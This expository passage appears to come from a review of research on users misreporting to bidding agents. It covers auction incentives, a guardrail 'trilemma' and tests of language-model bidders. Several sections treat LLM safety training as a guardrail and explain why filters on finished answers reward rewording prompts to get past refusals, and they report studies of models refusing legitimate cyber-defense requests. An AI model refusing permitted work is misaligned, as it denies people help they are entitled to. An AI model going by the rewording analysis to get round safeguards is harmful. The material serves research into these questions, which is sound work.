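| Firm 1 reports 3/8, and firm 2's output stays the same | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.583 | 0.0208 |
| Firm 1 reports 3/8, and firm 2's agent adjusts | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.0313 |
| Both firms report 2/5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.0200 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces too much, which would reduce the firm's profit if the other agent's output stayed the same. But the other agent responds by producing less, and firm 1 earns more than it would have by reporting honestly. Firm 1's output of 0.25 is also what it would choose if it could commit to an output first and let its rival adapt. Its agent would never make that commitment on its own, because it only looks for the best response to what the rival has been doing. A principal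 can therefore gain by misleading its agent even if the agent plays well against every rival. Firm 2 has the same incentive, however, and when each firm's report is the best response to the other's, both report a cost of 2/5 and earn less than if both had been honest.

The choice of learning algorithm can remove most of the incentive to misreport, at least in first-price auctions. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, consider a buyer whose value changes from one auction to the next. They cite a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that such a buyer can gain by misreporting to any mean-based algorithm, so the reassuring result for fixed values doesn't carry over. Kumar and colleagues propose an algorithm that instead adjusts its bidding rule slightly after each auction, in the direction that would have earned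 more. They prove that the total gain from any misreport over T auctions grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average gain per auction shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### Budgets and cost targets

Advertisers often report a constraint to their bidding agent instead of a value. The constraint is a budget, or a target that limits the average cost per sale, and the agent wins as much as it can within it. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024) show in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* that an advertiser can win more by understating her budget.

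In their example, two advertisers compete for four searches. Each search has room for one advertisement, and a platform sells that space in a separate second-price auction. The advertisers value the searches as follows.

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

Each agent multiplies all its advertiser's values by a single number and bids the results. Advertiser 1 has a budget of 20 and advertiser 2 has one of 49. If both report honestly, the agents can settle on multipliers of 0.7 and 0.91. Advertiser 1 then wins the first two searches, which are worth 42.1 to her, and pays 19.1. Her agent can't also afford the third, and advertiser 2 wins the other two for 35.

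Now suppose advertiser 1 claims a budget of only 10. The agents can then settle on multipliers of 1 and about 0.22, and she wins the first three searches, worth 72.1, for 10. Her agent's higher bids raise advertiser 2's prices but not her own, which depend on the other agent's bids. The third and fourth searches would now cost advertiser 2 a total of 50, one more than its budget, so its agent wins only the fourth.

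Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers can gain in this way under both first-price and second-price rules, whether they report budgets or targets. With two advertisers, the incentive disappears under conditions that require them to value the various searches similarly. This suggests that advertisers have less reason to lie when competition is intense for every search. Honesty is also optimal in first-price auctions if each agent must use a single multiplier for all its bids. But a single multiplier is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so advertisers might get around the restriction by splitting one campaign into several with different constraints.

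How much these failures matter depends on which outcome advertisers expect. Even if advertiser 1 honestly reports 20, the agents could settle on multipliers of 1 and 0.4, and she would win the same three searches for 18.4. Alimohammadi and colleagues count honesty as optimal only if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any false report. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, think this test is too strict. They compare honesty and lying by their worst outcomes, as a cautious advertiser would, and by their best outcomes, as an optimist would. They find that in second-price auctions neither kind of advertiser gains by reporting a target below the true one.

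Their result covers targets but not budgets, and if agents must use a single multiplier, it covers only two advertisers. The proof for agents that can bid freely also relies on outcomes in which the winning agent bids without limit to keep the others out. Bidding this high doesn't raise what the winner pays, because the losing bids determine the price, but real bidding software may never reach these outcomes. More generally, W is a single number only when each report leads to one outcome. If a report can lead to several, calculating what a lie is worth requires an assumption about which one the principal should expect.

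### When no report is true

In each of these cases the principal could have told the truth, but sometimes the form that the agent's provider offers has no field for it. Suppose an advertiser values her first 100 clicks at $2 each, the next 100 at $1 each, and any further clicks at nothing, but can enter only a budget and a maximum bid. If clicks turn out to cost $0.80, she wants 200 of them, for $160. If they cost $1.50, she wants 100, for $150. No combination of entries gives her both. A budget of $150 leaves her 12.5 worthwhile clicks short at the lower price, while a budget of $160 buys about 7 clicks at the higher price that cost more than they are worth to her. None of the possible entries expresses her true values, and the best one depends on the price she expects.

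In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) study markets in which every advertiser may be in this position. They point out that incentive compatibility doesn't apply there because it compares honest reports with false ones. W has no meaning there for the same reason, but one can still compare the best payoff the advertiser can reach with the best payoff possible.

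Even an advertiser whose preferences fit the form may do better by entering something else. In an example from Feng and colleagues, two advertisers enter only budgets and split a supply of identical advertising space in proportion to them. If the first enters 1, the second gets 90% of the space by entering 9 and 99% by entering 99. Suppose the second values the entire space at 16 and has plenty of money. She could report this exactly on the form, with a maximum bid of 16 and no budget limit, but she would then pay full value for everything she won and gain nothing. If the first still enters 1, her best budget is 3. She then pays 3 for three quarters of the space, which is worth 12 to her, and gains 9.

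Feng and colleagues can't ask whether advertisers are honest, so they ask how much value the market loses when all advertisers choose their entries strategically. They measure value by the total amount that advertisers would be willing to pay for what they receive. In first-price auctions where no advertiser can gain by changing her entries, this total is at least half of the highest possible if none of them chooses at random. It is at least a quarter if advertisers choose at random or don't know one another's preferences. Both guarantees hold even if advertisers' preferences are far more complicated than the form can express.

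Both guarantees still hold if the form asks only for a budget. If it asks only for a maximum bid, the best possible total can exceed the actual one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. Advertisers need the budget field mainly to protect against an unexpectedly large bill. A provider that wants a short form should therefore drop the maximum bid first.

### An old result under a new name?

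An economist could object that the identity only restates the taxation principle, under which an incentive-compatible rule amounts to giving each person her favourite item from a menu. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the principle at least to a 1979 paper by Hammond, and its name to a 1981 paper by Guesnerie. The reachable set is such a menu. W is zero exactly when the honest report gets the principal her favourite item, and the proof of the identity uses only this fact. Dube concedes much of the point, writing that the identity "generalizes and renames" the reversal that Kolumbus and Nisan found.

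The objection is mathematically right, but the two results have different uses. Economists use the taxation principle to design rules that make honesty optimal. The identity applies to an existing agent, perhaps a badly built one, and measures how much the user can gain by lying to it. In the first-price auction, the agent that bids the full reported value and the one with three possible bids both fail the test for honesty, but the user gains 33.3 by lying to the first and only 5.3 by lying to the second. She can also compare W with R to see whether a different report would help or whether she needs a different agent.

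A user or provider can also estimate W without knowing how the agent works inside. They need only try many reports, observe the resulting actions and calculate what each would earn, as Dube later does with language models. Dube proves that calculating W exactly can be as hard as some of the hardest counting problems in computer science, because it may require averaging over an enormous number of combinations of the other participants' types. Random sampling avoids this difficulty, but a search that misses the most profitable lie makes the agent look more trustworthy than it is, so Dube recommends methods that err towards overstating W.

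An estimate also applies only to the version of the agent that someone tested. Suppose n agents take part, an update changes none of their actions by more than Δ, and changing any one action by one unit changes a participant's payoff by at most L. Dube shows that the update can then raise the gain from misreporting by at most 2LnΔ. The condition on payoffs fails in a single auction with known bids, because a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins. The bound is useful for an auction only if uncertainty about the other bids smooths out such jumps. Where the bound applies, a provider can add up the changes from successive updates and repeat the test only when the total reaches a set level.

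## The trade-off between a binding limit, honest reports and lost options

A guardrail changes the action that follows each report, so it can give a user a reason to lie to the agent when she had none before. Dube asks whether a guardrail can change what an agent does without either creating such a reason or depriving the user of her best outcome, and answers with a theorem that Dube calls a trilemma.

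Take a principal of type θ, and let a* be the best action that she could get from the agent without the guardrail. Dube assumes that only one action is best. The guardrail is a rule, c, that replaces each action a with an action c(a), which may be the same one. It can only pick replacements that some report could already produce. With the guardrail in place, an honest report leads to c(a(θ)). Dube then defines three properties:

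- The guardrail is *binding* if an honest report does not lead to the best action, so that c(a(θ)) ≠ a*.
- It is *truthful* if honesty is still the principal's best choice, so that W = 0 with the guardrail in place.
- It is *capability-preserving* if some report still leads to a*.

"Capability" here means what the principal can get from the agent, so a guardrail can reduce it without making the agent less skilled.

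By the theorem, no guardrail can be truthful, capability-preserving and binding at once. To see why, suppose a guardrail is truthful and capability-preserving. The principal can still reach a*, and since the guardrail adds no new actions, a* is still her best option. Because the guardrail is truthful, reporting honestly is optimal, so it must lead to an action as good for her as a*. Only a* is that good, so an honest report leads to a*, and the guardrail is not binding.

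Any two of the three properties can occur together, as the example of the user who values the item at 200 and whose agent bids half the reported value shows. The softer guardrail, which counts only 0.4 of each unit above 40, is binding and capability-preserving. The hard cap of 40 is binding and truthful. A hard cap of 150 is truthful and capability-preserving, because it still allows her ideal bid of 100.

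### How much a binding guardrail costs

Capability loss, κ, is the payoff of a* minus the best payoff that the principal can still reach with the guardrail in place. W is that best remaining payoff minus what an honest report earns. When one adds the two, the best remaining payoff cancels:

κ + W = u(a*, θ) − u(c(a(θ)), θ).

The right-hand side is how much an honest principal loses relative to her best action. A principal who picks the most profitable report loses only κ, so W is the extra loss from reporting honestly.

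To turn this equation into a lower bound, Dube needs to know how quickly the payoff falls as the action moves away from a*. The best action is (ε, δ)-*sharp* if every reachable action at a distance of at least ε from it is worth at least δ less. If the guardrail leaves the honest action at least ε away from a*, then

κ + W ≥ δ.

In the auction, the distance is the difference between two bids. A user with a value of 200 who bids b instead of 100 loses (b − 100)²/300, so a displacement of ε loses her ε²/300. She loses 0.33 if her bid is 10 too low and 12 if it is 60 too low. In general, if the payoff curves downwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere, then δ is at least (μ/2)ε². When the payoff is smooth, mild limits reduce it only slightly, because halving the displacement cuts the loss to a quarter.

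In other auctions, a small departure from the best bid costs the user more. Suppose the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80. The user's best bid is then 80, which always wins and gives her 120. Bidding 4 less than her best bid costs her 2.2 in this auction, but only 0.05 when the rival may bid up to 300.

The next table applies several guardrails to the original auction. Each of them alters the bid after the agent has picked it.

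| Guardrail | Bid after an honest report of 200 | Best bid that some report produces | κ | W | Honest user's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softer guardrail | 64 | 100 | 0 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| Softer guardrail, on a form that rejects values above 300 | 64 | 84 | 0.85 | 3.47 | 4.32 |
| Hard cap of 64 | 64 | 64 | 4.32 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Hard cap of 40 | 40 | 40 | 12.00 | 0 | 12.00 |

As before, the user can get her bid of 100 under the softer guardrail by reporting 380, but the hard cap keeps the bid at or below 40 whatever she reports.

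Dube describes the bound as a conservation law, in which a designer can divide a fixed loss between κ and W but cannot reduce it. The three guardrails that produce a bid of 64 fit that description. The hard cap of 40 costs almost three times as much as the softer guardrail because it moves the honest bid further. The bound sets the minimum loss for a given displacement, but the designer also chooses the size of the displacement. The softer guardrail rewards lying and the hard cap of 40 doesn't, but that cap is also more severe, so the hard cap of 64 is the better comparison.

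The loss from a given displacement can exceed the floor. In the auction where the rival bids at most 80, the floor for a displacement of 20 is 15. A bid that is 20 too low costs the user exactly 15, but a guardrail that pushed her bid 20 too high would cost her 20.

### Cases the theorem does not cover

Suppose two shops sell the same item at the same price, and a guardrail redirects the agent's order from one to the other. The guardrail has changed the purchase, but the user loses nothing and has no reason to lie. Dube's theorem excludes this case by assuming that only one action is best. The bound does cover it, but with δ equal to zero, since another action is just as good. Near-ties are probably more common, and the user loses little when the blocked action has a close substitute. If the other shop charges 1 more, for example, the redirected order costs the user 1, and κ and W can add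 up to no more than that.

Dube's definition of "binding" also differs from the everyday one. The agent that bids the full reported value earns an honest user nothing. A guardrail that halves every bid lowers hers to 100 and gives her a payoff of 33.3. Under Dube's definition, this guardrail is non-binding, even though it changes every bid, because an honest report now leads to the best action. It is also truthful and capability-preserving. A guardrail that leaves this agent's bids unchanged is binding, because an honest report leads to a bid of 200 instead of the best bid, 100. Dube acknowledges this and explains that whether a guardrail is binding depends on both the guardrail and the agent.

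A binding guardrail can therefore be good for the principal. The softer guardrail costs an honest user 4.32 when her agent bids half the reported value. It also binds when her agent bids the full value, but there it reduces her bid from 200 to 104 and raises her payoff from 0 to 33.28. κ + W compares the honest result with the best action she could have reached, but an honest report to a poor agent would not have produced that action even without the guardrail. A guardrail helps her if her payoff is higher with it than without it. The caps on biased agents raised the principal's payoff because the agents' own choices were wrong.

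The proof also requires that the guardrail add no new actions. In the earlier example, the agent can bid only 50, 70 or 150, and it bids 150 after an honest report of 200, although 70 would be better. If a guardrail reduces any bid above 100 to 100, an honest report earns 33.3, no other report earns more, and a bid of 70 is still available. The guardrail is therefore truthful and capability-preserving. It is also binding, since the honest report does not lead to a bid of 70. All three properties hold because the guardrail adds a bid of 100, which no report could produce before. A guardrail that passes hard questions to a human expert could have the same effect.

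Whether lying helps the user can also depend on which values the form accepts. If it rejects anything above 300, she can't enter the 380 that would undo the softer guardrail. The highest bid she can get is 84, and part of her loss becomes a loss of capability, as the second row of the table shows. Dube gives a general version. Suppose there are finitely many possible bids, the agent always makes the best one for the value reported, and the guardrail never raises a bid. If every user can still get her best bid, then every bid the agent used to make must still be available. Because the guardrail never raises a bid, the highest can only come from the agent's original highest bid, so the guardrail must leave that bid unchanged. The same then holds for the second-highest and so on down to the lowest, so the guardrail changes nothing. A guardrail that lowers any of such an agent's bids must therefore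 prevent some user from getting her best bid, unless the form accepts values that no user really has.

Dube also assumes that lying is free. In practice, a user may need time to find a report that works, and she may risk losing her account. If that effort and risk are as bad for her as losing 5, lying isn't worth the 4.32 she would recover from the softer guardrail. Honesty is then optimal and the guardrail is binding. She bears the loss, even though she could still get her best bid by lying. Economists and computer scientists have studied the cost of lying in other settings. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Kephart and Conitzer with finding, in 2016, conditions on that cost under which a designer loses nothing by using only rules that make honesty optimal.

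Finally, κ and W measure only the principal's payoff. Suppose a coding agent can repair a firm's website in two ways. The quick repair is worth 10 to the firm but exposes other people's data, doing them a harm of 50. The slow repair is worth 7 and exposes nothing. A guardrail that rules out the quick repair has a capability loss of 3, even though it prevents the harm of 50. A regulator would presumably accept that loss. A capability-preserving guardrail can therefore be undesirable, since here it would let the firm still get the harmful repair by describing its needs differently.

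### Who bears the cost

An honest user loses κ + W, while a user who reports whatever serves her best loses only κ. Under the softer guardrail, κ is zero, so a user who exaggerates by the right amount loses nothing and makes the same bids she would have made without the guardrail. If the guardrail was meant to hold bids down, it fails with these users. An honest user loses W, which is larger for users with more at stake. It is 0.12 for a user who values the item at 100 and 14.5 for one who values it at 300.

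The consequences are more serious when a limit exists to prevent harm, because people who intend harm have little reason to be honest about it. Suppose 100 people ask an agent about a software weakness, and 95 of them want to protect their own systems. A detailed answer is worth 10 to each of the 95, and a general answer is worth 4. The other 5 would each use a detailed answer to do 200 in damage. The provider considers two limits. Under the first, the agent gives a general answer to any request that sounds suspicious, but people can still get the details by describing themselves differently. Under the second, the agent leaves the details out of every answer.

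If all 95 defenders describe themselves honestly and sound suspicious, they lose 6 each under either limit, or 570 in total. If all 5 attackers misdescribe themselves, the limit based on descriptions prevents no damage. Removing the details prevents damage of 1,000 and gives nobody a reason to lie. If each attacker would do damage of only 100, removing the details would prevent 500, which is less than the defenders lose, so the provider would do best to impose no limit. In both cases, the limit based on descriptions is worse than no limit.

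That comparison changes if misreporting takes skill. If only 2 of the 5 attackers find a description that works, the limit based on descriptions prevents damage of 600, slightly more than the loss it causes. It can do better than removing the details if defenders get past it more easily than attackers do. A provider might arrange this by asking for evidence that attackers would struggle to produce. Without such evidence, attackers may well be more persistent than defenders, since they expect the limit to apply to them.

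Removing an action for everyone makes honest reporting possible but does not guarantee it. The softer guardrail with a maximum report of 300 prevents the user's best bid, yet she still gains by exaggerating. Reports stay honest only if the limit also gives an honest user the best remaining action.

### Refusals and the incentive to reword

Dube applies the theorem to language models by treating safety training as the guardrail and everything that some prompt can elicit as the reachable set. If the training changes the answer to an honest request but another prompt would still get a better answer, the user has a reason to look for that prompt. Dube identifies this as the incentive behind prompt engineering and jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold). The theorem does not establish that such a prompt exists for any particular model, or how hard it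 would be to find. It also applies equally to a defender whose legitimate question the model refused and an attacker with the same question, since both would gain from a full answer.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how restrictions affect honest users. It examines 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made to language models at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where the students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting evasive and deliberately vague answers as refusals. Refusals were most common for the tasks that most resemble an attacker's work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs.

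The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned the competition, the user's defensive role or some other sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed these statements from the refused requests and tried again, and the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If an answer is worth 1 and a refusal 0, a student gained about 0.08 per request by leaving out a true statement, which is a rough estimate of W. It may be too high, because a model sometimes answers the same request on a second attempt. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

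The models had some reason to disregard the students' statements, because an attacker can claim authorisation just as easily. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or break into it. The company acknowledges that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered legitimate work.

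A developer can instead limit what the answer contains, whatever the user says about herself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. When the researchers asked o3 for the same technical information about fireworks in two wordings, it answered one in full and refused the other. A user who was refused therefore had a reason to try another wording.

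The newer training scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and rewards the model with the product of the two scores. A very helpful answer that clearly breaks the safety rules scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. An answer that is half as helpful but entirely safe gets a reward of 0.5. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the rules allow, instead of deciding whether the person asking deserves an answer.

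Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of answers safe under the newer method and 87% under the older one. They found the newer model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older model's in 30%. The researchers also compared the severity of unsafe answers from o3 and the released GPT-5. Among the answers an automated grader classed as unsafe on questions about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not account for the whole improvement.

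In Dube's terms, such training should replace some within-range regret with capability loss. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the fireworks question was worded in the way that o3 had answered, and suggested getting them from the manufacturer. This should prevent an attacker from getting the figures by lying, but it also denies them to a licensed professional who needs them and asks honestly. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often users still gain by rewording a request, so their experiments are better evidence that the training makes answers safer and more helpful than that it weakens the incentive to misreport.

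OpenAI's rules also leave one reward for dishonesty. The model is supposed to refuse anyone who states a clear intention to do harm, even if they request general information that it would give to other people. Someone with such an intention therefore benefits from hiding it, but if the limit on answers works, they get only the general information that everyone else can have.

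## Filtering the agent's choice or letting it choose among permitted actions

Two guardrails can permit the same actions but differ in whether they reward lying. Suppose a provider permits bids of up to 80 in the earlier first-price auction, where the user values the item at 200 and her best bid is 100. The provider could cancel any higher bid. If the agent doesn't know about the limit and the user reports her value honestly, it bids 100, the provider cancels the bid, and she gets nothing. If she claims a value of 160 instead, the agent bids 80 and she gains 32 on average. An agent that knows the limit and chooses the best permitted bid would bid 80 after an honest report, so she would have no reason to lie.

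A guardrail can alter a choice that the agent has already made, which is *output clipping*, or the agent can choose from only the permitted actions, which is *choice within the permitted set*. Dube calls the second "constraint-aware decoding", after the step in which a language model produces its output. The table compares the two for the limit of 80 and for the softer guardrail of the earlier sections, which counts only 0.4 of each unit above 40. The softer guardrail turns a bid of 300, the highest the auction accepts, into 144.

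| Permitted bids | How the limit works | Bid after an honest report | Expected payoff | W | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 80 | The provider cancels higher bids | None | 0 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| 0 to 80 | The provider reduces higher bids to 80 | 80 | 32.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0 to 80 | The agent picks the best permitted bid | 80 | 32.0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0 to 144 | The softer guardrail reduces the agent's bid | 64 | 29.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
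| 0 to 144 | The agent picks the best permitted bid | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

Dube's *loyalty lemma* explains why W is zero whenever the agent picks the best permitted bid. Let C be a fixed set of actions, and suppose that, for every report, the agent takes the action in C that is best for a principal of the reported type. An honest report then gets the principal the best action in C, and any other report gets her an action in C that is no better, so W is zero for every type. The argument holds under any auction rules, and also outside auctions. If every participant's agent is loyal in this sense, the whole arrangement is incentive compatible.

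The *placement proposition* applies the lemma to guardrails. Let a* again be the principal's best reachable action when there is no limit, and let D be the set of permitted actions.

- If the agent takes the best action in D for the reported type, honesty is optimal. The principal loses capability exactly when D leaves out a*.
- If the guardrail clips the agent's output and D contains a*, a binding guardrail always makes lying profitable.
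- If the guardrail clips the agent's output and D leaves out a*, honesty may or may not remain optimal.

The first two rows of the table illustrate the third case. Both clip the bid, which doesn't reward a lie, whereas cancelling it does. So the order of events matters less than whether the final action is the best permitted one for the reported type. A filter that receives only the agent's choice often can't identify that action. Moving to the nearest permitted action works in this auction because bids nearer to 100 are always better for the user, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose an agent chooses a room for 100 guests, but a rule excludes it and the filter substitutes the nearest size, a room for 95. The host would have preferred the room for 110, and she could have got it by claiming to have 110 guests.

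In the last row of the table, this user bids 100, as she would without the limit. This follows from the trilemma, since a limit that keeps both honesty and her best action can't be binding. A provider that wants her to bid less has to remove 100 from the permitted set. The agent's knowledge of the limit then ensures only that she gets the best of the remaining actions.

The lemma also requires an agent that serves its principal. Suppose the agent instead tries to win as often as possible without bidding more than the reported value, and bids of up to 144 are permitted. If the user honestly reports 200, the agent bids 144 and her payoff is 26.9. If she reports 100, she gets her ideal bid. Her W is 6.5, although the agent knows the limit and obeys it. Dube says the most consequential question the paper leaves open is how to certify whose interests an agent serves.

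Dube concludes that honest prompting stays optimal when a safety rule is built into how a language model chooses its answer, but that a filter on the finished answer rewards users for rewording their prompts. The claim about filters holds only when some rewording gets past the filter. A filter that recognises the prohibited content however the user asks for it works like a hard cap.

### Twenty-five models under a soft cap

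Dube tested output clipping on commercial models in July 2026. Each of 25 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, bid for one client in the first-price auction. Dube instructed each model to maximise the client's expected surplus but did not mention the softer guardrail, which a program applied to each returned bid. Each model gave one bid for each of 25 reported values, from 50 to 650 in steps of 25. Because the model receives only the reported value, the same 25 bids show what clients with true values of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 would get from the honest report and from each false one. For each client, W is the highest payoff from any of the 25 reports minus the payoff from the honest report.

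Averaged over the five clients, W was positive for all 25 models. Seventeen of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, always bid half of the reported value, up to the auction's maximum of 300, so their results were identical. On average, their W was 5.79 and the most profitable report was 1.76 times the true value. Their clients would have fared as follows, with bids shown after the guardrail has reduced them.

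| True value | Bid after an honest report | Most profitable report | Bid after that report | W | W as a share of the best reachable payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 125 | 49 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 150 | 54 | 250 | 74 | 1.47 | 8% |
| 200 | 64 | 375 | 99 | 4.32 | 13% |
| 250 | 74 | 500 | 124 | 8.67 | 17% |
| 300 | 84 | 600 | 144 | 14.40 | 19% |

The seventeen matching results count for much less than seventeen separate confirmations. If a model bids half of the reported value, the guardrail makes a client with value v bid 0.3 × (v − 80) too little, and the payoff formula gives a W of about 0.0003 × (v − 80)², whatever else the model does. Dube learned from the models only that most of them bid half. The incentive to exaggerate then follows by arithmetic from the cap Dube designed.

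The other eight models bid less regularly, and their W ranged from 2.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.77 for GPT-4o. Clients did best by being honest only with Flash-Lite, and only when their value was 100. If a model tends to bid too high, for example, the guardrail corrects part of the error, so the client has less to gain by lying.

Dube repeated the test in two other auctions with one model from each provider: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Grok 4.3. In the first, the rival's bid fell between 0 and 200, the average W was 6.17, and the best report averaged 1.55 times the true value. The second was a second-price auction, where, without a guardrail, a client has no reason to lie if her agent bids her full value. All five models bid the full value, and under the guardrail the average W was 5.44, with a best report of 1.54 times the true value.

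In the second-price auction, lying recovers only a small part of what the guardrail costs the client. An honest client loses 18.4 on average compared with bidding her value, and she can't recover about 13 of that, whatever she reports. The client with a value of 300 can't recover anything, so her W is zero. Her honest report already produces a bid of 300, which the guardrail lowers to 144, the highest bid any client can get.

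Dube also recalculated the original results as if a hard cap of 40 had replaced the softer guardrail. W fell to zero for all 25 models, and capability fell by an average of 16.2.

### Letting the models choose

To test choice within the permitted set, Dube asked the same five models which of four bids would maximise the client's surplus: a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reported value. In another test, the models could name any bid, but the prompt gave the formula of the softer guardrail and asked them to take it into account. The table gives the average W in each case.

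| Model | Guardrail applied without the model's knowledge | Choice from a menu | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 0 | 8.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 0 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.39 | 9.50 |

Four of the five models chose the best bid from the menu, half of the reported value, so their clients had no reason to lie. GPT-4o chose three quarters. A client with a value of 200 would do best to report a value of about 133, so that GPT-4o would bid 100, which is half of the true value. GPT-4o made the same choice in 14 of 15 trials in which Dube shuffled the options, so their order doesn't explain the mistake. It bid almost exactly half when it could name its own bid, so the menu made its bidding worse.

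Knowing about a limit helps an agent serve its principal better only if the agent can work out what the limit implies. Disclosing the formula gave the models a harder problem, because an agent has to submit 190 to end up with a bid of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 calculated such bids correctly or very nearly correctly. The other three models overcorrected, and their clients would have gained more by lying than when the models didn't know about the guardrail.

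Neither test shows that honesty survives a limit that constrains the client. In one test, the menu always includes half of the reported value, so an honest client can still get her best bid. The menu also changes with the report, whereas the loyalty lemma assumes one fixed set of actions. In the other test, an agent that submits 190 to obtain 100 undoes the guardrail. The client can be honest because the agent exaggerates for her, but the provider doesn't get the lower bids it wanted. A better test would offer every client the same menu, without her best bid, and check whether the models pick the best remaining one.

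The study is also one author's preprint about one stylised task, and Dube says it illustrates the mechanism and does not measure the effect of any model's safety training. No other group appears to have repeated it, but several have studied how language models bid without a guardrail. In those studies too, strong models often find the right bid, though less consistently than Dube's table suggests.

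*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in published experiments. GPT-5-mini, one of the seventeen models Dube tested, bid almost exactly as theory predicts. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o missed the theoretical bid by more than people did, and people were off by about 25%. GPT-4o did much better in Dube's test, so its accuracy may depend on how the experimenter describes the auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes applied the first-price formula in second-price auctions. In the 145 bidding plans with this error, its bids averaged $8.81 too low. A client whose agent made this error would gain by exaggerating how much they value the item, even without a guardrail. Dube's second-price test, which used a single bid per report, found no sign of this problem.

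In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models menus of five or seven bids, each with its estimated chance of winning, and asked for the most profitable one. The models rarely got the arithmetic wrong, but they often passed over the best bid after their own written calculations had ranked it first. Four of them had a marked tendency to pick the highest bid instead. In auctions based on eBay prices, the highest bid made up 40 to 48% of these four models' wrong answers, compared with about 18% if they had erred at random. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after 768 tokens (word fragments), mistakes cost bidders 7 to 17% of the surplus available to them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the five models tested recovered at least 91% of the gap between answering without reasoning and always choosing correctly.

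GPT-4o's choice from Dube's menu was also too high, though it wasn't the highest option. Khaleti and colleagues did not test any of the largest commercial models, so it is unclear whether the two errors have the same cause. They estimate that correcting the errors would reduce sellers' revenue by $13,000 to $55,000 per 1,000 auctions, so a platform that earns money from high bids has little reason to make its bidding agents more loyal.

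Their remedy is a form of output clipping. A program compares the model's answer with the numbers in its reasoning and, if they disagree, replaces the bid with one from an exact calculator. With reasoning cut off at 768 tokens, this raised the share of the gap recovered on eBay from 42–85% to 84–100%, depending on the model. The filter can help because it has the bidder's value and recalculates the best bid from it. A filter with that information can satisfy the loyalty lemma even though it acts after the agent has chosen.

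### Estimating W and checking it again

In Dube's auction, anyone can calculate W by comparing 25 payoffs. With many participants, calculating W exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

Dube's proof constructs a game in which calculating one participant's average gain from lying requires counting the solutions of a logical formula. Suppose there are 50 other participants, each with a type of either yes or no, and take any formula with one yes-or-no variable for each of them. The participant gets 0 if she is honest. If she lies, she gets 1 when the others' types make the formula true and 0 otherwise. When every combination of types is equally likely, her average gain from lying is the share of the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations that make the formula true. Anyone who could calculate W quickly for every such game could therefore count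 the solutions of every formula quickly, which computer scientists believe to be impossible.

Estimating the share is much easier. One can draw combinations at random and count how often the lie pays. If it pays half the time, 100 draws give an estimate with a typical error of 0.05, and 10,000 draws reduce the error to 0.005. Drawing on work by Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, Dube shows that with N draws the error in the largest gain from lying is, with probability 1 − δ, at most on the order of

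H√((d/N) ln(N/d)) + H√((1/N) ln(n/δ)).

Here H is the highest possible payoff, n is the number of participants, and d measures how complicated the pattern of possible gains is. Apart from a slowly changing logarithm, the error falls as 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many draws. The value of d is a small constant for an agent that multiplies every value by a single number. For a language model that accepts any text, d may be so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee.

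More draws don't help if the search never tries the most profitable lie. Had Dube tested reports only up to 300, the average W for the seventeen matching models would have been about 1.6 instead of 5.79, and the client with a value of 300 would have seemed to have no reason to lie. One can extend the range of numerical reports until the payoff stops rising, but written requests have no such range, so a low estimate may mean only that nobody has yet thought of the right wording. Dube's remedy is a search that errs on the high side, plus a margin for sampling error.

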